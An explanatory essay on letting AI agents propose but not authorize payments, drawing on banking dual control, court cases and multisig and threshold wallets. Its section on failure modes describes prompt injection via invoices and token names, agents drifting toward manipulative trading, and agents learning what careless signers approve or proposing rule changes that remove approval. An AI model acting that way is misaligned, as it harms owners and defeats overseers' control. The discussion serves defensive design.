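# Separating proposal from authorization for AI agents that move money or assets

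## What it means to let an agent propose but not authorize

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, some of which can now move money. Companies use agents to prepare supplier payments, and people who own cryptocurrency let agents trade it. One way to limit the danger is to split each transaction into two steps. The agent proposes the transaction by drafting and submitting it. A separate party, the signer, authorizes it by making the decision that lets it take effect. The signer may be one person, several people who each hold a key, or another program. Businesses split payments between employees in this way long before AI agents existed, and most parts of the version for agents come from that practice.

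Suppose a supplier emails a company a bill for $18,400. The agent reads the attachment, finds the matching purchase order, looks up the supplier's account number and enters a transfer in the company's banking system, where it waits. The bank sends the money only after a finance officer compares the transfer with the invoice and clicks "approve". The agent's login can create a waiting payment but not release it. When people hold both roles, banks call this arrangement maker-checker. If the officer is on holiday and nobody stands in, the supplier doesn't get paid.

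Suppose the company instead gives the agent a card number or the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the agent reads the bill and pays it in a single run. Its owner may have told it to ask before paying anything above $1,000, but that rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the payment goes through even if the agent ignores it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features that only prevent mistakes as protection, since a determined user can get around them. By that standard, an agent that holds the key and usually asks first has a mistake-prevention feature, not protection. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls it unacceptable to let an agent use an unconstrained corporate card or private key, and suggests that a bank might let agents prepare instructions but refuse to let an outside agent sign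 them.

Propose-only agents already handle large sums. Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, reported in August that its payment agent had prepared 14 batches in its first five weeks, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. Coupa's announcement says the agent "autonomously ran" the batches and doesn't mention the approval step, but according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a human or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves. A batch averages about 171 payments and $1.4 million, so if one approval releases a whole batch, the approver is responsible for about 171 payments at once.

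Base's *Approval Mode* describes a similar arrangement for agents connected to cryptocurrency accounts on Base, a blockchain network. Whenever the agent asks to send or swap assets, it receives a web link and a request number. The user opens the link and approves the action in their own account, while the agent keeps checking the request number to see whether the action has gone through.

### Where the idea comes from

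The most general account of the split comes from economics. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break a decision in an organisation into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out what was ratified;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how the decision makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

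The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group the two as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". In the invoice example, the agent initiates the payment, the finance officer ratifies it, the banking software implements it, and whoever reconciles the accounts at the end of the month monitors it.

Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate the management of decisions from control over them when the people managing decisions don't bear much of the resulting gains and losses. A manager who spends other people's money may spend it in ways they would not like. A small firm can do without the separation because the owner often makes the decisions and loses their own money when one goes wrong. This exception doesn't seem to apply to AI agents, which have no savings and can only waste other people's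 money, so on this theory they are very clear candidates for outside control.

The theory also explains why the control is hard to do well. Organisations let whoever has the detailed knowledge initiate proposals, because that knowledge is hard to pass on. The person ratifying a proposal will therefore often know less about it than whoever drafted it. A finance officer facing 171 payments is in this position, and so is anyone asked to approve a trade that an agent worked out from a few hundred pages of market data.

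Computer security has a similar principle, called separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit it to Roger Needham, include it among their eight design principles for protecting information. It holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Once different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. It is easy to overlook that this protection depends on keeping the keys apart, since anyone who gets hold of both can open the lock alone.

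David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea into business computing in 1987 under the name separation of duty. In their example of a purchase, one employee authorizes the order, a second records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes the payment. These employees would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never came, and Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion defeats the scheme. Unlike the two-key lock, their scheme also has some of the employees check the books against what actually happened, such as whether the goods arrived. A finance officer who compares an agent's draft only with the agent's own summary of the invoice can refuse the payment but has no independent evidence for judging it.

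### Keys, signatures and payments that stay paid

A bank's software separates proposal from authorization by letting one login draft a payment and another release it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a bank, so cryptography has to enforce the separation.

Each ordinary account on a blockchain has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public key computed from it that anyone may see. To send money, the owner's software combines the private key with the details of the transaction to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact transaction, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount has been changed. For these accounts, the signature is the network's only check on who sent a transaction, so a valid one is accepted whether it comes from the owner, a thief or an agent. This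 is why Gong says that possessing a standard private key amounts to unilateral control.

A signature shows that something applied the key to the data, but not that anyone read or understood the data.

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses from them, shows balances and signs transactions. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger, not in the wallet. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction triggers it and updates the ledger by preset rules. It can hold assets and release them only when, for example, two of three listed keys have signed (a multisig wallet). A threshold signature gets a similar result by splitting one key into shares.

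*Human approval for AI agent actions*, documentation from the smart-contract wallet company Safe, describes a set-up in which an agent and two people each hold one key, and any two of the three can move the money. The agent signs each proposal as it submits it, so only one of the two people has to approve. Safe says collecting approvals can take minutes or hours, and its overview of agent set-ups lists this one as "Highest security, but not the fastest".

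Waiting may be worth it because blockchain payments are so hard to undo. According to NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), in normal operation nobody can change a transaction once the network has published it. The payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it, although there are exceptions, such as dollar-backed tokens that their issuers can freeze. Banks offer more recourse. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a bank can ask the receiving bank to send back a mistaken transfer, although these requests often fail, especially once the recipient has withdrawn the money. *Ethereum Agent*, a blog post by the software firm LambdaClass, warns that on a blockchain there is no bank to call, no transaction to reverse, and no dispute to file. The firm is promoting its own toolkit for agents and so has a reason to stress the risk, but it is mostly right on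 this point.

This changes how much protection each of the four steps has to provide. When a company pays by bank transfer, an accountant who spots a bad payment during monitoring the next morning has a chance of getting the money back. On a blockchain, the accountant can usually only learn from the mistake, so nearly all the protection has to come before the transfer, at ratification.

### Four ways for a payment to go wrong

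The simplest case is an honest agent that makes a mistake. In February 2026, an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $441,000 on paper. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's creator, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. A user asked for a small sum, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent decided to send roughly $300 in tokens. But its software had crashed earlier, and the restart had wiped its working knowledge of what it owned. By Pash's account, the agent bought a few tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole amount for the new purchase and sent all of it. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

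The agent held the key, so it needed no one's approval to send 53 million tokens, worth $441,000, to a stranger who had asked for a few hundred dollars. A person asked to approve that transfer would presumably have refused. Separate approval matters for more ordinary errors too. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction because of an encoding error or an incorrect unit conversion.

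An agent can also work properly and still act on malicious text. Language models take in instructions and information through the same channel, so a sentence planted in a document can act as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Mao and colleagues list places where a trading agent might encounter one, including news articles, social media posts, token names and transaction memo fields. Invoices belong on the list too, since outsiders write them to get paid. Safe is referring to this kind of attack when it claims that nobody can compromise the account by convincing the agent to execute a malicious transaction. The claim holds for the agent alone, but it assumes that the same text won't also convince the human.

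An agent may also pursue something its owner doesn't want even though nobody has deceived it. This case is the closest to Fama and Jensen's manager, except that the agent's aims come from its training and instructions rather than from private interests. Mao and colleagues cite modest evidence that trading agents can drift into behaviour resembling market manipulation when their nominal goal is only to maximise profit. An owner might not notice for some time, since the payments would look like successful trading.

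Last, an outsider may take over the agent by stealing its credentials or corrupting a tool it relies on. The outsider can then take the money if the agent holds the only key, but can only draft transactions if the agent is limited to proposing them. In Safe's two-of-three example, the outsider also gains one valid signature and still needs another from a person.

Saltzer and Schroeder's categories of accident, deception and breach of trust cover this list fairly well, and in principle one signer guards against everything on it. But a signer who catches every mistake may still miss most of the frauds, because mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point aren't disguised as normal payments. A fraudster who has planted text or taken over the agent will try to make the draft look routine, and an agent with aims of its own might do the same if it has learned what gets approved.

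Ratification is also limited because it is only a veto. A signer can use it to stop a bad payment, but even a perfect signer can't use it to produce a good payment that the agent never drafted.

### Whether the signer's judgement matters

The main question about any such arrangement is whether the outcome depends on the signer's judgement or whether the same payments would go through without it. An approval button doesn't settle this. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule requiring such approval a "prescript" and define it as one that introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". The technical design can guarantee that opportunity, but it can't ensure that the signer uses it.

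It is hard to tell from approval records whether a signer reviews payments or rubber-stamps them, meaning they approve everything. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 payments and five of them are bad. A careful signer who catches all five approves 99.5% of the payments, and a rubber-stamping signer approves 100%. The two logs are almost the same, differing only in the five payments that the approval step exists to stop. To tell the signers apart, someone has to know which payments were bad and compare how often each signer approves bad payments with how often they approve good ones.

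Fama and Jensen described a similar puzzle with company boards. They thought that when a chief executive seems to dominate a board completely, it more often means the executive has learned to work with the board's controls than that the separation has collapsed. In that case, the board shapes decisions without visibly blocking any. The same could hold for an agent whose developers have tuned it on past rejections until it drafts only what a careful signer would approve. But the agent could also have learned to draft what a careless signer will approve, and the log would look the same in both cases.

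Neither Coupa nor PYMNTS reports how many of the 14 batches at Coupa's customers an approver changed or sent back. That number would help a little, although even a zero would be ambiguous for the reasons above.

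## Dual control of payments in banks and companies

Dual control is the rule that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Banks and companies have applied it to payments for decades, and some of the failures ended in court, so there is a good public record of what it does and doesn't stop. Nearly all of it concerns people. In maker-checker, an agent that drafts payments takes the place of the maker, the employee who enters them.

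### From entry to reconciliation

If an accounts clerk handled the earlier $18,400 supplier bill instead of the agent, the clerk would type the supplier's name, account number and amount into the banking system. The software can reject an account number with a missing digit and may flag an invoice that the company has already paid, but it can't determine whether the company owes the money.

A second employee then checks the entry against the invoice, the purchase order and the record that the goods arrived. This catches mistyped amounts, payments to the wrong supplier and bills for things nobody ordered. To spot a fake invoice, the checker has to look up the purchase order in the company's own records instead of relying on what the clerk attached. Some banks hide the amount from the checker, who has to retype it from the invoice so that the software can compare the two entries. This takes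 longer, but it makes the checker read the invoice.

The checker, or a third person if the sum is large, then releases the payment by logging in under their own name and sending it. The separate login stops clerks from paying themselves and stops a thief who has stolen only the clerk's password. This step adds no new information about whether the bill is genuine.

Now suppose the supplier's email also mentions a change of bank. If a fraudster wrote that email, the invoice may be correct in every other respect, and the clerk's entry will match it. The defence is a call-back, in which someone phones the supplier on a number the company already had on file, not the one in the email, and asks whether the account has changed. This is usually the only step before payment in which anyone gets evidence from outside the company.

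The last step is reconciliation, in which someone who neither entered nor released the payment compares the bank statement with the company's ledger. This can catch errors that everyone else missed and payments that bypassed the procedure. But by then the money has left the account, and the company has to get it back.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US federal agencies set common standards for examining banks, issued guidance on internet banking in 2005. *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, relies on it heavily. The guidance calls a password alone inadequate and recommends combining two kinds of proof, such as a password and a bank card. By 2009 and 2010, however, thieves had software that could steal an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer.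 A 2011 supplement added approval by two people on different devices to the list of useful controls.

The court gave two arguments for dual control. First, a thief would need a second, independent set of credentials, and two employees of one company are unlikely to fall for the same scam. Second, a thief with only one set would leave a pending payment in the queue that nobody at the company recognised, which would alert the company. The second argument seems stronger, because the first assumes that the thief has to fool each employee separately, and a thief already inside the company's network may not have to.

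### Revlon, $81 trillion and Bangladesh Bank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders behind a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it accidentally repaid the principal as well, with its own money and three years early. According to the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeals decision in the lawsuit that followed, Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, offered no easy way to make the interest payment by itself. Staff had to enter the whole loan as repaid and then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

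Citibank required three people to approve a transaction like this, a rule it called "six-eye" approval. An employee of the contractor Wipro entered the payment, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Flexcube sent the money out of the bank unless the user suppressed the transfer. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that suppressing it required entries in three fields, and that all three employees believed one was enough. They went ahead despite an on-screen warning that money would leave the bank.

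The approvals added very little protection because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. A fourth approver who had learned Flexcube from the same colleagues would probably have approved the payment as well. Comparing the money coming in with the total going out might have caught the error, because Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest and the comparison would have shown a gap of roughly $894 million.

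Citibank found the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Revlon seemed deeply insolvent, and its loans were trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so lenders who had just been repaid in full had a strong reason to keep the money. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders holding about $385 million agreed to return it, but the managers for a group holding more than $500 million refused. The trial court ruled for that group in February 2021. After two years of litigation, the appeals court vacated the judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment.

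The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Citigroup, Citibank's parent, had made an even larger error in April 2024. Staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Both the employee who entered the credit and a second employee assigned to check it missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citigroup reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

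The checker could have seen that $81 trillion was wrong just by reading the number, without a purchase order, so missing it suggests that approval had become a routine. The employee who caught the error was looking at balances instead of the transaction, which is closer to reconciliation than to approval. The error was caught in time because the credit was still inside the bank, whereas the Revlon money had already gone to other firms when Citibank noticed.

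In both Citi cases, the bank's own employees approved the transaction, but the thieves who stole from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 didn't need an employee's approval. Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. In a civil complaint, Bangladesh Bank (2019) alleges that North Korean hackers emailed its employees fake job applications containing a link to malicious software. The hackers had a hidden way into the bank's network by March 2015 and explored it for most of a year. They also stole login details, including those for SWIFT.

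The hackers sent their payment orders on Thursday, 4 February 2016, after the close of business and just before Bangladesh's Friday–Saturday weekend. The orders totaled about $951 million, according to the US indictment cited in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes the orders as "fraudulently authenticated", meaning they passed SWIFT's origin checks although nobody at the bank had authorized them.

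Dual control gives little protection against an intruder of this kind. If the bank's software requires one login to create a message and another to approve it, an intruder who has both logins can create and approve the message alone. The two-key lock has the same weakness, but two passwords typed on the same compromised network are easier to steal than two keys kept in different buildings.

Other banks stopped part of the theft. About $101 million left the account in New York, but a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million because of irregularities. The other $81,001,662.12 went to four accounts in the Philippines that someone had opened nine months earlier under invented names, with $500 in each. Bangladesh Bank says the New York Fed also didn't carry out orders to send about $170 million to a fifth account of the same kind. These are allegations in a lawsuit, although the American criminal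 charges describe the hacking similarly.

The BBC's *The Lazarus heist* describes how staff in Dhaka restarted a printer and found urgent messages from the New York Fed querying the instructions it had received. These messages were a kind of call-back, but they arrived at a weekend and through the same system the hackers had broken into. A call to a known telephone number would have avoided the compromised system, but only helped if somebody answered.

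### Who bears the loss

When a control fails and the money can't be recovered, the law determines who bears the loss. For wire transfers by American businesses, the main rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt. A separate federal statute covers consumers' transfers.

Under Article 4A, the bank generally bears the loss if it carries out a payment order that the customer never authorized. It can shift the loss by proving that the customer did authorize the order, or that the law of agency binds the customer to it. (Agency law sets out when one party's acts bind another, and has nothing to do with AI agents in particular.) Banks can rarely prove this, because they seldom know who was at the keyboard. Article 4A therefore gives them a second route, with three conditions:

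- the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, and it was a "commercially reasonable" way of guarding against unauthorized orders;
- the bank followed the procedure and any written instructions from the customer that limited which orders it could accept;
- the bank accepted the order in good faith.

To decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes and circumstances, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payments. It also considers what alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. The official comment on Article 4A sets a fairly low standard, since the procedure must be reasonable for that customer and bank but needn't be the best available. If the customer turns down a reasonable procedure the bank offered, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by the result, the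 customer takes the risk.

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, lost $440,000 after declining two safeguards its bank offered, daily limits and dual control. The bank, BancorpSouth, already protected online payments with passwords and software that recognised each employee's computer. In November 2009, a director at Choice forwarded the bank a warning about emails that steal passwords and asked whether the bank could limit foreign wire transfers. The bank couldn't block only foreign wires and recommended dual control again. The director replied that one colleague was often alone in the office, so dual control would be really tough "unless we all shared pass words".

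Four months later, a virus gave a thief one employee's password and a way to imitate her computer. The thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus in a single wire, and attempts to recover it failed.

The Eighth Circuit held that Choice had to bear the whole loss. It rejected the argument that the office was too small for dual control, because the two people don't have to be there at the same time. One can enter a payment in the morning and the other can approve it in the afternoon, and an escrow company generally knows its closing dates in advance. The court also revived BancorpSouth's claim for its legal fees, which the trial court had dismissed.

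Choice argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person who checks every payment for signs of trouble. The court rejected this as a general rule. A BancorpSouth executive had testified that the bank handled tens of thousands of wires for roughly 400,000 account holders and couldn't practicably review each one. The stolen wire carried the memo "invoice:equipment", which is odd for a company with little use for equipment, but the court thought it unrealistic to expect bank staff to remember what every customer does. Their job was to route orders that had already passed the security checks.

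Banks sometimes lose these cases. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), another federal appeals court held that a bank's procedures weren't commercially reasonable. The bank's software had flagged a series of thefts as high-risk, but nobody at the bank had acted on the warnings. Still, a business that turns down dual control will probably bear the loss from a theft that dual control would have stopped.

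None of this would have helped Citibank in the Revlon case, because Article 4A's security procedures are meant to establish that an order really comes from the customer, and nobody had impersonated anyone. Citibank had to rely on the law of restitution, which usually requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it. The parties spent two years arguing about the exceptions. An agent can cause either kind of loss, by paying a thief or by overpaying a real supplier.

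### When an agent starts the payment

It seems settled in American law that an AI agent can't itself be liable. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports the law firm Gamma Law's analysis that AI systems have no legal personhood and that courts can't impose damages on software. A court therefore has to assign responsibility to a person or a firm, such as the user, the developer or the company that runs the platform, but ruling out the agent doesn't determine which one.

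Under Article 4A, a company would probably bear the loss if its agent were tricked into wiring money to a thief, although this is a reading of the rules and not a ruling on agents. Suppose the company gives the agent a login that can both enter and release payments, and a sentence planted in an invoice causes the agent to pay the thief. The bank sees the right password from the right computer. It could argue that the company authorized the order by giving the agent that login. If a court disagreed, the bank could still argue that it had followed a reasonable procedure to which the company had agreed. The company's position would be even weaker if it had declined the bank's offer of dual control so that the agent could work alone, which is very close to what Choice did.

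It is unclear how long today's procedures will count as reasonable. Passwords and device checks can't distinguish an agent following its owner's wishes from one following a fraudster's instructions. In *Choice Escrow*, the court accepted that guidance from 2005 may have been inadequate against thieves by 2010. A customer could make the same argument about procedures designed before agents had logins. Banks could respond by offering dual control for agents' payments, which would protect them well against claims from customers who declined it.

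Consumers' purchases raise a different problem. In an example from *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026), a user gives an agent a $5,000 budget for a family holiday, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was within the agent's authority, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Existing dispute rules may offer some remedy, but Wagman argues that they don't clearly establish who bears the loss when the agent's judgement fails. It could be the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, or a merchant whose own agent persuaded the user's agent to accept worse terms. A mandate, the signed record of what the user allowed, can prove what the agent had permission to buy but not that it chose sensibly.

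Wagman would decide in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes, perhaps by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeits. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, mostly avoids the question because the user has to approve every purchase. Wagman, who founded an AI company, expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". If she is right, user approval will disappear before anyone has decided who pays for the mistakes it now prevents.

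On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published one of the more detailed official proposals, a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS wrote it with eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders, rather than agents that only make recommendations.

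SAFR has four parts, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). One confirms which agent is acting and what it may do, and another stores the rules that apply to it. An engine compares each proposed action with those rules before anything happens, and a log records every decision. There are four possible results. The action goes ahead automatically, goes ahead with a flag for later review, waits for a person to approve it, or fails outright. A bank might let the agent pay a regular supplier's $900 bill, flag one for $5,000, hold the $18,400 bill for a finance officer and refuse any payment to an account that the supplier has never used. (These amounts are invented, and each institution would choose its own.)

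Maker-checker requires a person to approve every payment, while SAFR requires a person's approval only for payments that the rules hold back and lets a program decide the rest. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* attributes this to agents increasingly acting too fast for people to intervene in practice. The amount of human control under SAFR therefore depends on the rules each institution writes, and a bank with generous limits could run the whole system while rarely asking anyone to approve a payment.

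The proposal isn't binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that the broader AI risk guidelines it was still finalising would also cover agents. A framework that another Singaporean agency published in January 2026 is closer to traditional dual control. As Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) summarises it, organisations should define significant checkpoints at which a human must approve, and should make people "meaningfully accountable" for their agents. SAFR's log would help a court or an insurer work out what happened after a loss, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay.

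### Whether the old controls suit an agent

Some people in the payments industry think the existing controls are nearly enough. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX argues that programmable controls, like those companies already use with virtual cards, could solve one of the hardest problems with AI agents. A virtual card is a card number that a company can restrict, for example to one supplier and one amount. WEX has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument has some merit, because a payment system that blocks the maker's login from releasing money works the same way whether a clerk or an agent is using that login. Even a highly intelligent agent can't get past the restriction without obtaining the second login or persuading its holder to approve the payment.

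An agent might make dual control easier for small firms. Choice's director complained that one employee was often alone in the office. With an agent as maker, that employee could act as checker, and every payment would need two steps. This would help against the agent's mistakes, but if the agent ran on the employee's computer, it wouldn't do much against the thief who robbed Choice, because one virus could reach both logins.

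The objection is that these controls assumed a maker who works at human speed, produces a human volume of payments and can be disciplined. The point about speed seems weak for ordinary bills, because a supplier with 30-day terms can wait until Monday for a payment that an agent drafted at two on Saturday morning. Trading is harder, since a price may last for seconds and an hour's delay can make the approval worthless. A company that lets payments go out at any hour to avoid delay also gives thieves a time when nobody is watching, which is what the Bangladesh Bank hackers planned around.

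Checking every payment is mostly a problem at high volume. If a checker spent three minutes comparing each of the 2,395 payments from Coupa's agent with its documents, the work would take about 120 hours over the five weeks, or 24 hours a week, which one employee could manage. At ten times the volume, the company would need six full-time checkers, and its managers would probably question whether the agent was worth buying. They could hire the checkers anyway, let a program clear the routine payments, or have one person approve batches without reading them. BancorpSouth's testimony suggests that banks had too many wires to read individually long before agents arrived, and stopped doing so.

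A clerk who enters a false invoice risks dismissal and prison, which deters most clerks before any checker looks at their work. Two employees who want to steal together each have to trust the other not to report it. An agent has no job or freedom to lose. Its owner can shut it down or retrain it afterwards, but that isn't much of a deterrent. On the other hand, an agent has no gambling debts to tempt it, and a company can test it on thousands of fake invoices before giving it a login. These tests can show how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but they are much less informative about how it will handle a fraudster who is writing new invoices to fool it.

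A company could partly replace the missing deterrent by making one employee answerable for everything the agent drafts. The obvious candidate is the finance officer who approves the payments and already sees every one, but that officer would then answer for both the draft and the approval, which maker-checker is meant to divide between two people.

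## How shared-key wallets enforce the separation

A cryptocurrency wallet has no bank to refuse a payment that only the agent has approved, so the wallet itself has to block it. In a multisig wallet, a smart contract counts the signatures on each transaction and rejects any transaction with too few. In a threshold-signature wallet, nobody holds enough of the key to sign alone. Both designs can stop an agent from moving money by itself, but one enforces more of the approval process than the other.

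### Inside a multisig

Suppose the company pays the $18,400 bill in dollar-backed tokens from a 2-of-3 wallet that runs on Safe's contract. According to the Safe Foundation, the contract stores its owners' addresses and a threshold, the minimum number of owners who must approve a transaction. The wallet has no private key of its own, so a thief could not empty it by stealing a single secret.

The agent first drafts the transaction, which gives a destination, an amount of the network's own currency and, if needed, encoded instructions. For a token payment, the destination is the token's contract, and the supplier's address and the $18,400 appear only in the encoded instructions.

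Software then computes a hash of the draft, a fixed-length number that identifies its exact contents. Changing the amount by one dollar gives a completely different hash. *Safe*, the contract's published source code by George and Meissner, combines ten fields of the transaction with the wallet's address and a number identifying the network. One of the ten fields is a counter that goes up with each transaction, so nobody can use the same approvals to pay the supplier twice. Including the wallet's address stops anyone from reusing the approvals on another wallet with the same owners.

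Each owner signs the transaction's hash with their own private key, and the owners don't have to be online at the same time. A signature is valid even if the owner saw a false description of the transaction. Thieves exploited this to rob the exchange Bybit in 2025.

Finally, someone submits the transaction and the signatures to the contract. It doesn't matter who, because the contract checks the signatures and not the sender. It then runs through these steps:

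1. It recomputes the hash from the submitted details.
2. It works out which address produced each signature and checks that the address is on the current owner list.
3. It checks that enough different owners have signed.
4. It executes the transaction if every check passes, and otherwise cancels it.

If the agent changed the supplier's address after the humans had signed, the first step would produce a new hash and their signatures would no longer match it. The signatures must also be sorted by owner address, so the contract can easily reject two signatures from the same owner.

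The same threshold covers changes to the wallet. Any two owners of a 2-of-3 wallet can pay a supplier, replace the third owner, or lower the threshold to one. They can also enable a module, an add-on contract that moves money without the owners' signatures. So an agent might propose a change to the rules instead of a payment, and owners who approve it carelessly could let the agent pay without their approval from then on.

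### One key in several shares

Threshold signatures don't require a smart contract. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes schemes in which several parties jointly perform a cryptographic operation, such as signing, while each holds only a share of the private key. The result is interchangeable with one produced by a single key.

Any two of three people can use a key that none of them has. Suppose the key is 42. The line y = 42 + 5x passes through 42 at x = 0, and each person gets one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Two points determine a line, so any two people could work out the key. One point doesn't help, because a line through it could pass through any number at x = 0. A 3-of-5 scheme uses a parabola instead, which takes three points to determine.

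The first two people could recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 2 × 47 − 52 = 42. But they can sign without recovering it. Suppose signing means multiplying the key by a number computed from the transaction, say 10. Each person multiplies their own share by 10, so the first gets 470 and the second gets 520. Combining the results in the same way gives 2 × 470 − 520 = 420, which is 10 times the key, and neither person had to show the other their share.

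In this toy example, anyone could divide 420 by 10 to find the key. Real schemes prevent this by mixing in random numbers that the holders generate jointly, and use numbers almost 80 digits long. Schnorr signatures, which several blockchains accept, follow the example fairly closely. ECDSA signatures, which ordinary Ethereum accounts use, have a less convenient formula, and the holders usually need several rounds of messages to produce one.

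No one needs to know the key at the start either. Each person can choose a random line, send everyone the line's value at the recipient's position, and add up the values they receive. The sum of the lines is another line, and its starting point becomes the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of ways to connect agents to blockchains, notes that the whole key in such wallets never exists in one place, even during signing.

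A payment from a shared-key wallet carries one ordinary signature, like a payment from a single key, so the wallet works on any network that accepts that signature type and avoids the extra fees of running a contract. Fireblocks and BitGo, which supply wallets to institutions, both use this technique, according to *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026). But enough holders have to be online together to sign, so an attacker who can't steal the money may still be able to block payments by knocking some of them offline.

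The arithmetic enforces only the number of shares needed to sign. It can't express a rule such as "the finance officer must approve anything above $5,000". Companies keep those rules in separate software that controls when signing requests go to the share holders. Fireblocks' *Segregate Duties* tells customers to decide separately who will initiate, who will approve and who will sign transactions. Fireblocks' *Policy rule parameters* lists two user roles that can initiate a transaction only if the rule names someone else to sign it. Either role would suit an agent, with a person signing from their phone.

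### Rules, records and replacements

In a multisig, the approval rule is part of the contract, and every computer that processes the transaction applies it. In a threshold wallet, some of the rules depend on a company's software and on whoever configures it. For example, Fireblocks warns customers not to put one person in two approver groups on the same rule, because that person's approval would then count twice. Safe's contract rejects a second signature from the same address without anyone configuring this, but it cannot detect when one person controls two addresses.

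Approval rules are also easier to change when they are only settings in software. This is convenient when a company has a new finance officer, but administrators then need as much protection as signers, because an intruder who can edit the rules may not need to fool an approver.

The two designs leave different records. A multisig payment shows publicly which owner keys signed it, so after a bad payment anyone can check whether the agent's key was one of them. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, call such schemes accountable and say they are widely used in finance. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so the company has to rely on its own logs to find out who signed. Adding a signed list of the signers' names wouldn't solve this, because the signers could list somebody else. Boneh and Komlo (2022), in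 *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, designed a scheme that reveals nothing about the signers to the public but lets someone with a tracing key identify them. Privacy has some value here because a public list of owners shows thieves which keys to go after.

In a contract wallet, the remaining owners can replace a signer by approving a transaction that swaps one address for another. Once that transaction executes, the removed key no longer counts toward approvals. The wallet keeps its address, which OpenZeppelin's *Multisig Account* also lists as an advantage of its own contract. In Bitcoin's form of multisig, the owners' keys together make up the wallet's public key, so replacing one changes the public key.

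Holders of a threshold key can replace their shares without changing the key. In the example above, they could add the line y = 3x to the old one. The shares become 50, 58 and 66, and the key is still 42, since 2 × 50 − 58 = 42. An old share no longer works with a new one. Boneh and colleagues imagine a thief who breaks into one holder's computer every week. If the holders never replace their shares, the thief eventually has enough to sign, but if they replace them daily, the stolen shares can't be combined to sign.

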